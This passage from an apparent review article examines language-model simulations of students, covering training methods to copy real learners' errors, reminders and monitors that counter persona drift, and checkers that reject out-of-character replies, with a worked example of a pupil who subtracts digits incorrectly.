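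The trained model overcorrected for length. Prompted models had written longer turns than real students, but its turns averaged only 2.3 words, compared with 4.1 for real students. It also played every student in much the same way, although some real students write at length and others keep saying that they are lost. The model had only the current dialogue to work from, and the first few turns contain almost no information about the student.

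Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, therefore used each student's past work. Their data come from a mathematics platform and cover 670 students, 1,775 dialogues and 66,705 answers to practice questions. One model reads a student's last eight answers and last three dialogues and writes a profile of the student's knowledge, progress, misconceptions, behaviour and style. A second model uses the profile to write the student's next turn.

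The researchers trained both models. They rewarded the first when the profile it wrote made the student's actual words more probable. To make the second model use the profile, they had it reply from the profile of a different student, whose mastery of a relevant skill clearly differed. When that reply differed enough from what the real student wrote, they trained the model to prefer the real turn. The table gives the share of turns that matched the real student's, for students the models had not seen in training.

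| Simulator | Same kind of turn | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the full history in its prompt | 49.5% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on dialogues | 58.6% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with recent history | 60.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with profiles | 64.4% | 51.6% | 14.9% |

Summarising the history was not enough by itself. On one part of the data, a model with untuned profiles matched 11.5 per cent of errors, about the same as one with the raw history (11.2 per cent). The figure reached 15.0 per cent only after both models were trained further.

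Duan and colleagues show how the profiles changed for one student. GPT's original profile mentioned no recurring misconception, while the tuned one recorded that the student was unsure about the properties of square numbers. The tuned profile is more useful for a simulator, but training rewarded profiles that predicted the student's words, and no teacher checked whether the diagnosis was right.

### Programs that are still wrong

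Programming courses keep a fuller record, because software stores every attempt a student submits. In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas turned such records into conversations between a student and an automatic grader. In their example, a student has to compute an average but uses an undefined variable, and the grader reports the error. The second version runs but counts the first number twice, so it passes one of eight tests, and the third version passes all eight.

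Koutcheme and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 1,762 such sequences from one term and tested them on students from the following year. One of their metrics, coverage, measures competence leakage directly. The model takes over partway through a student's work and stops once it submits a perfect program. Coverage is the share of the student's remaining attempts, up to five, for which the model was still working.

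Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning had a coverage of 53 per cent, so in almost half of the cases the model had finished while the student was still struggling. Fine-tuning raised coverage to 92 per cent. A version trained without the grader's messages also reached 92 per cent, so the students' programs accounted for the gain in coverage.

An additional training stage teaches the model not to skip ahead of the student's progress. It pairs the student's next program with the first later one that received a different grade, and trains the model to prefer the next program.

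The simulated students represent only some of the class. The researchers left out programs that couldn't run because of syntax errors, as well as students who never passed a test. In 97 per cent of the training sequences, the student ends with full marks, so the model was trained on very few who give up.

### One simulator for each student

*StudentSim* trains a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so the first stage trains a shared model for each subject on the records of 100 or 200 people. The second stage continues the training on one person's records. In an experiment with three chess players, replacing the shared records with many repetitions of each player's own records lowered the share of correctly predicted moves from 51 to 46 per cent.

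The table compares the results with those of GPT-5.4, which received a description of the student in its prompt. Fidelity measures how well the simulator reproduces the student's moves, answers or pattern of writing errors. Responsiveness is the share of cases in which the simulator reaches the right response after guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: trained | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: trained |
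|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The large difference in chess fidelity is partly due to unequal information. The trained simulator's prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, but GPT-5.4's prompt did not. Maia2 alone, which scored 0.45, is a fairer comparison. The gains in fidelity were small in the other two subjects.

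The responsiveness figures measure what the simulators learned to do, not how real students react. In the chess and mathematics training data, a language model wrote the guidance, and the response attributed to the student is always the best move or the right answer. No real student's response to that guidance was recorded. The simulated mathematics students reached the right answer 88 per cent of the time even when the tutor only asked leading questions, which is more often than many teachers would expect from a real class.

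This behaviour is also easy to train. In one chess experiment, a simulator trained on records without guidance reached the right move 17 per cent of the time. When 2.5 per cent of the records included guidance, the figure rose to 83 per cent, and fidelity stayed the same. The developer's choice of examples therefore mostly determines how willing the student is to learn.

### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

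*StudentSim* includes an experiment on whether such simulators help train tutors. The tutor, an 8-billion-parameter model, is given a chess position and a player's bad move, and writes advice. A simulated player then chooses again, and the program Stockfish measures how much better the new move is. The tutor's reward is based on this improvement.

One tutor practised with the shared version of the trained simulator rather than an individual player's. Another practised with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and a third had no such practice. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

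| Tutor's practice | Advice without misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| With GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| With the trained simulator | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the trained simulator was best on every measure, but the two rewards differed in more than the simulated student. Its reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board or departed from a questioning, Socratic style, and the reward with GPT-5.4 had neither penalty. Raters judged factual errors and fit for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, so this tutor had been trained on two of their three measures.

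The paper attributes the whole gain to the trained simulator because the extra terms are computed from its internal activations, which outsiders can't read in GPT-5.4. That access made the terms convenient to add, but a separate program could also have checked the advice for errors about the board. A comparison with a tutor trained on the simulator's moves alone would settle whether the simulator produced the whole gain. It would also be useful to know how the simulated player responds to irrelevant advice.

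### What each method needs

All these methods need more access to a model than prompting does. Most change its parameters, and blending needs the scores for every possible next word from two models that share a vocabulary. The methods differ more in the data they require, and in how far anyone has tested them beyond the original material, than in the access they need.

| Study | Aim | Data needed | Tested on |
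|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Remove | Questions sorted by concept | Python, one model |
| Liu and colleagues (blending) | Weaken | Questions and generated wrong solutions | Mathematics and science |
| Do and colleagues | Hide | Wrong answers labelled with misconceptions | Two mathematics collections, with transfer between them |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Keep to a description | Persona descriptions and a model judge | Three kinds of conversation |
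| Scarlatos and colleagues | Copy | Real tutoring dialogues | Mathematics on one platform |
| Duan and colleagues | Copy | Dialogues and answer histories | New students on one mathematics platform |
| Koutcheme and colleagues | Copy | Students' programs and a grader | The next year's students in one course |
| *StudentSim* | Copy and respond to guidance | Many people's records, plus some from each person | Three subjects, trained separately |

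There is almost no evidence that this training transfers to a new subject. *StudentSim* shows that one training recipe works in three subjects, but each needed its own data and its own shared model. Simulating chemistry students would first require collecting chemistry records, whereas a prompt would need only a new description. Once a shared model exists, adding characters takes relatively little computing. The individual simulators took roughly 20 hours in total on a single graphics processor, compared with about 150 for the shared models.

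Raphael is an unusually easy case because his formula can generate any number of wrong answers, along with the steps that lead to them, without data from real children. The training would also have to include addition and subtraction without borrowing, since small models trained on a single misconception have started to fail problems that it shouldn't affect. It would also need examples in which a teacher objects or gives hints and Raphael still keeps to his method. Most characters that designers want have no such formula, and for them the choice of method depends largely on which records already exist.

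## Checking and correcting a character during a conversation

A simulated pupil can fall out of character even after careful prompting or training, so some systems also intervene during the conversation. The software can restate the persona to the model before it writes a reply. It can also check a draft reply against the persona and, if it doesn't fit, have the model rewrite it before the teacher sees it.

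### Three kinds of reminder

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several reminders on a type of persona that tends to fade in free conversation, a student with ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B), two symptom levels and six conditions, for a total of 1,200. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

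The software has two separate parts, an *observer* that only measures and a *corrector* that intervenes. After every four turns, the observer has the same four models rate the student in those turns on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. These judges don't see the persona description. The corrector inserts a message before the student's next reply, and the software removes it after that reply. The friend never sees the message. The observer works the same way in every condition, so the researchers could compare corrected conversations with uncorrected ones.

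The corrector sends one of three messages:

- **Repeated persona:** the full description of the student again.
- **Short reminder:** two fixed sentences, beginning "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt."
- **Specific instruction:** two to four new sentences about what to change. Another model, the monitor, writes them after comparing the student's latest ratings with its first ones. If the student no longer seems restless, for example, the monitor might tell it to show this in the current situation.

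With a fixed schedule, the message came after turns 8, 16 and 24. With drift-triggered timing, it could come after any rating from turn 8 to turn 24, but only if the total had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first rating. The specific instruction was always drift-triggered.

| Condition | First rating | Last rating | Later decline per rating | Reduction in that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
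| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Repeated persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Repeated persona, drift-triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, drift-triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, drift-triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every message slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant at either symptom level alone. For the student with moderate symptoms, the short reminder was not significantly better than nothing.

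Waiting for drift gave no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. It also used more messages, with a median of five short reminders or four repetitions of the persona per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The trigger was probably too sensitive. Judging from the figures, ratings fell by roughly 5 to 8 points between turns 4 and 8, before any message could take effect, so many conversations would have passed the threshold at the first opportunity.

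The benefit also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals in which the persona was repeated and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals in which it wasn't. The second figure includes the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast. In separate runs with five scheduled messages instead of three, the overall decline was only slightly smaller.

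### What the 87 per cent measures

The largest figure covers only the decline after turn 8. Over the whole conversation, ratings fell by 7.7 points with the specific instruction and by 19.9 without any intervention, so the decline was about 61 per cent smaller with the instruction. The monitor's target was the first rating, but the student ended well below it. The instructions seem to have done more to prevent further decline than to reverse the earlier decline.

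A bigger problem is that the monitor received the same 18 items the judges later used to score the student, along with the target, current rating and difference for each. If the rating for losing things has dropped, the monitor can have the student mention a lost worksheet, and the rating will rise even if the student is no more convincing in any other way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* acknowledges this. Scoring the same conversations with a different questionnaire, or with human raters, would show how much of the gain remains.

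The target was also the student's own early behaviour rather than the persona description. If a simulated pupil borrowed correctly in his first few answers, such a corrector would help him keep borrowing. A designer can avoid this for Raphael, the third-grader who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, by using the behaviour stated in his profile as the monitor's target.

The experiment also leaves unclear which part of the specific instruction helped. The monitor had the recent conversation, the item ratings and the persona, and it wrote a new message each time, while the other messages were fixed. A useful comparison would give the monitor the persona and the conversation but no ratings. Telling a model exactly what went wrong could plausibly help, but this experiment can't show that it works more than twice as well as repeating the persona.

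### Earlier reminders and a missing control

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had earlier tested reminders on models playing customers of a shop or an airline. At turns 4 and 7, the software restated the customer's goal. To measure drift, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next word, *q*, with those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation, *p*:

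*D* = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*).

The divergence is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, reminders reduced the divergence by up to 30 per cent, and a model judge's ratings rose by half a point on a five-point scale. In some cases the drift later resumed.

Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing indefinitely. They fit a line, *a* + *bD*, to the change in divergence *D* from one turn to the next. The expected change is zero when *D* is −*a*/*b*, which they take as the stable level. If *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, that level is 20, so a divergence of 24 would tend to fall by 2 and one of 16 to rise by 2. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. However, random variation alone can make *b* negative, since an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. The ADHD ratings, by contrast,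 kept falling through all 28 turns. The results may differ because an airline agent keeps asking about the customer's booking, which brings the goal up again, while a friend's questions need not bring up the student's symptoms.

Neither study included a placebo, a message of similar length that says nothing about the persona. Ding and colleagues did use placebos when they studied long programming sessions. They inserted one short exchange that reminded the model that it was an assistant and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, but the placebo results suggested a general reset of the model's style. An interruption may therefore help regardless of its content. This could explain part of the effect of the ADHD reminders, but not why different messages had different effects.

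### Testing a draft claim by claim

A reminder still leaves the next reply to the model. To catch a leak that gets past it, the software has to examine the draft. An early system of this kind is RoleFact, which Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes a draft from the character's profile and passages retrieved from the script.
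2. It splits the draft into single claims, such as "Harry produced a Patronus".
3. It checks each claim against the retrieved passages and keeps those that they support.
4. For every other claim, it asks itself several times whether the story supports it. If *k* of *m* answers are yes, the claim stays when *k*/*m* is at least 0.6.
5. It rewrites the draft without the claims that failed.

When there are five answers, a claim is kept only if at least three are yes. The researchers chose the threshold on separate questions, to balance removing false claims against leaving the character with something to say. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on questions meant to mislead the character, such as one to Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*.

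| Method | Share of claims that are supported | Supported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 61% | 3.8 |
| Keep only claims found in the retrieved passages | 65% | 2.8 |
| RoleFact | 72% | 3.7 |

The strict check in the middle row removes about one true claim from each reply, because the retrieved passages rarely contain everything the character knows. RoleFact avoids this by also relying on the model's memory of the story.

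That memory is a weak guard against competence leakage. Step 4 checks whether the story supports a claim, not whether the character could know it yet. A first-year Harry who mentions his Patronus could pass, because he produces one later in the story. RoleFact did reduce claims that drew on later parts of the story, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies when the questions concerned a particular scene. But lowering the threshold, which gives the model's memory more influence, increased such claims. To stop them reliably, the software would need to check each claim against a record of what the character knows at that moment.

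### Rejecting a pupil's reply

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, use such a record in TeachArena, a benchmark for AI tutors. In 100 of its tasks, a tutor talks to a simulated student with specified knowledge, gaps, misconceptions and emotions. A separate model call checks each draft of the student's reply and rejects it if it contradicts this profile or the student's earlier turns, or if it is too compliant. The model then writes another, and the tutor receives only the accepted reply. Another call then updates the record of what the student has learned.

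The student model runs at temperature 0, which means it always picks the most probable next word. Repeating the same request after a rejection would usually produce the same reply, so the software has to change the prompt, for example by adding the reason for the rejection.

The system in *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first predicts how a particular student will handle the next question, including any likely error, and fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the reply. A rule-based check and a model review then reject the reply if it is too complete, if the student understands too suddenly, or if a predicted error is missing. After a rejection, the model gets one more attempt with a stricter prompt.

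In one real conversation, a tutor asked a student to multiply out 3(*n* − 4), and the student wrote 3*n* − 4. Four simulators without these controls gave the correct answer, 3*n* − 12. *HACHIMI-II* predicted the error and reproduced it.

Most of the gain seems to come from the predicted state. On conversations from the Eedi platform, the full system matched 31.5 per cent of real errors in kind, place and cause. It matched 30.7 per cent without the limits, and only 9.9 per cent without the predicted state. The limits helped in other ways, such as keeping simulated scores closer to real ones on a Brazilian school exam.

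A check can also enforce a wrong prediction. In a second set of conversations, from Khan Academy, only about a third of the simulated errors occurred on turns where the real student also made one. When the prediction is wrong, a checker that requires the predicted error will reject the correct answer the real student gave.

### A draft that mentions borrowing

Suppose the teacher asks Raphael for 182 − 125 and the model drafts "57. I can't take 5 from 2, so I borrow a ten." A checker needs Raphael's profile, the conversation so far, the teacher's question and the draft. Xu and colleagues gave their model judges this information, along with a human's comments on an earlier failure, and asked whether the new reply fitted the profile. A yes or no is enough for research, but a checker in a running lesson should also return something the model can use to revise its draft.

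| What the checker returns | Value |
|---|---|
| Fits the profile | No |
| Kind of violation | Knowledge leakage |
| Evidence in the draft | "so I borrow a ten" |
| Rule it breaks | Always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column |
| Expected answer | 63 |
| Instruction for the next draft | Write the problem down and answer 63. Explain the steps only if the teacher asks. |

An ordinary program can calculate the expected answer from Raphael's formula, so a model only needs to judge the wording. The last line follows his profile. For any problem that starts from a number above 20, he says he is writing it down, and he explains his steps one at a time when asked.

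It would be simpler to search drafts for the word "borrow", but this would make mistakes in both directions.

| Draft | Word search | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| "57. I took a ten from the 8." | Accept | Reject, because he borrows without naming it |
| "63. I think I should have made the 2 bigger." | Accept | Reject, because he sees his own error |
| "Borrowing? That's not the way I do it." | Reject | Accept, because his profile calls for this when a teacher tries to teach him |

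A checker needs the earlier conversation as well as the latest question, because Raphael follows a teacher's directions only for the moment. If she has just led him through the borrowing step by step, 57 is a faithful answer. On the next problem he should return to his own method, so borrowing correctly would no longer be faithful.

### How a checker can block learning

Now suppose the designer wants a pupil who can learn. The teacher shows him why he can't swap the digits and how to take a ten from the next column, and the model drafts "57. I took a ten from the 8." If the checker still has the old record, it will flag a conflict and trigger another draft, in which the pupil answers 63. The teacher then thinks her explanation has failed and may abandon a good method.

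The order of the steps can prevent this. Ambati and colleagues update the student's record after the teacher's feedback and before the reply, so a checker added at the end would compare the draft with the new record.

| Procedure | 57 after a good explanation | 57 after "try again" |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Accepted | Accepted |
| Check against the old record | Blocked | Blocked |
| Update the record, then check | Accepted | Blocked |

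In TeachArena, the update comes after the check, so the checker has to detect from the conversation that the student has had a reason to improve. A mistake could affect the tutor's score, because the student's progress normally makes up a quarter of it. For example, a good tutor would lose marks if the checker blocked progress that resulted from the tutor's teaching.

The checker first has to determine whether the teacher's remark gave the pupil a reason to change its answer. A thoughtful reply isn't enough to show this. When Do and colleagues sorted pupils' replies, they asked whether a pupil who reached the right answer had engaged with the feedback, but strong models gave sensible explanations even after feedback that had nothing to do with the misconception.

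If the software updates the pupil's beliefs before checking his reply, the check depends on that update being right. If the software wrongly judges an explanation inadequate, the checker will hold the pupil to a misconception he should have lost. Many explanations are only half right, so a designer might let the checker accept a range of replies to them, including confusion or a partly corrected method.

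### How often checkers are wrong

Several studies have compared model judges with people on related decisions. The table shows how often they agreed, as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Among these studies, *Echoing* (2025) examines agents that take over their partner's role, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) role-play in long conversations.

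| Study | What the judge decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Echoing* | Whether a speaker has taken over the other's role | 91.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a pupil's reply breaks his profile | 81%, where at least three of four judges agreed |
| *Persistent Personas?* | How well a reply handles questions specific to the role | 72%, kappa 0.44 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether a student's turn contains a mathematical error | Kappa 0.80 |
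| Jiang and colleagues | What caused the error | Kappa 0.60 |

Model judges do best when the violation is obvious, such as a customer who starts talking like the seller. They are less reliable at identifying the cause of an error, which matters most when the character is a pupil with a particular misconception. People also disagree more about causes. Even recognising which character is speaking can be hard. In *PersonaEval* (2025), people identified the speaker in a dialogue 90.8 per cent of the time, and the models did worse.

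An agreement rate alone does not show how many good replies a checker would reject. The judge in *Echoing* found 95.1 per cent of the real cases, and 86.7 per cent of the cases it flagged were real. Together with the overall agreement, these figures imply that nearly half of the reviewed conversations contained the problem, and that the judge wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of those that did not.

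Suppose a checker of pupils' replies has the same error rates, but only 10 of 100 drafts leak. It will catch 9 or 10 of them and wrongly reject about 11 of the 90 faithful drafts, so more than half of its rejections will be mistakes. Many of these mistakes would cause little more than a delay, because the next draft will probably be faithful too. Mistakes that block learning are worse, because the checker is likely to repeat them on every new draft.

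Difficult questions cause the opposite problem. When Xu and colleagues replayed subtraction questions on which GPT-5.3-chat had already broken its profile, it did so again in up to 90 per cent of cases. If 90 of 100 drafts leak, the same checker will miss 4 or 5 of them and accept about 9 of the 10 faithful ones. Software that requests new drafts until one passes would then need seven or eight attempts on average, and about a third of the replies it accepted would still leak.

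This calculation assumes that every draft is an independent attempt from the same prompt. Telling the model what was wrong should improve the odds. For subtraction, the software can also supply the answer 63 and the steps behind it after one rejection, so that the model only has to word the reply.
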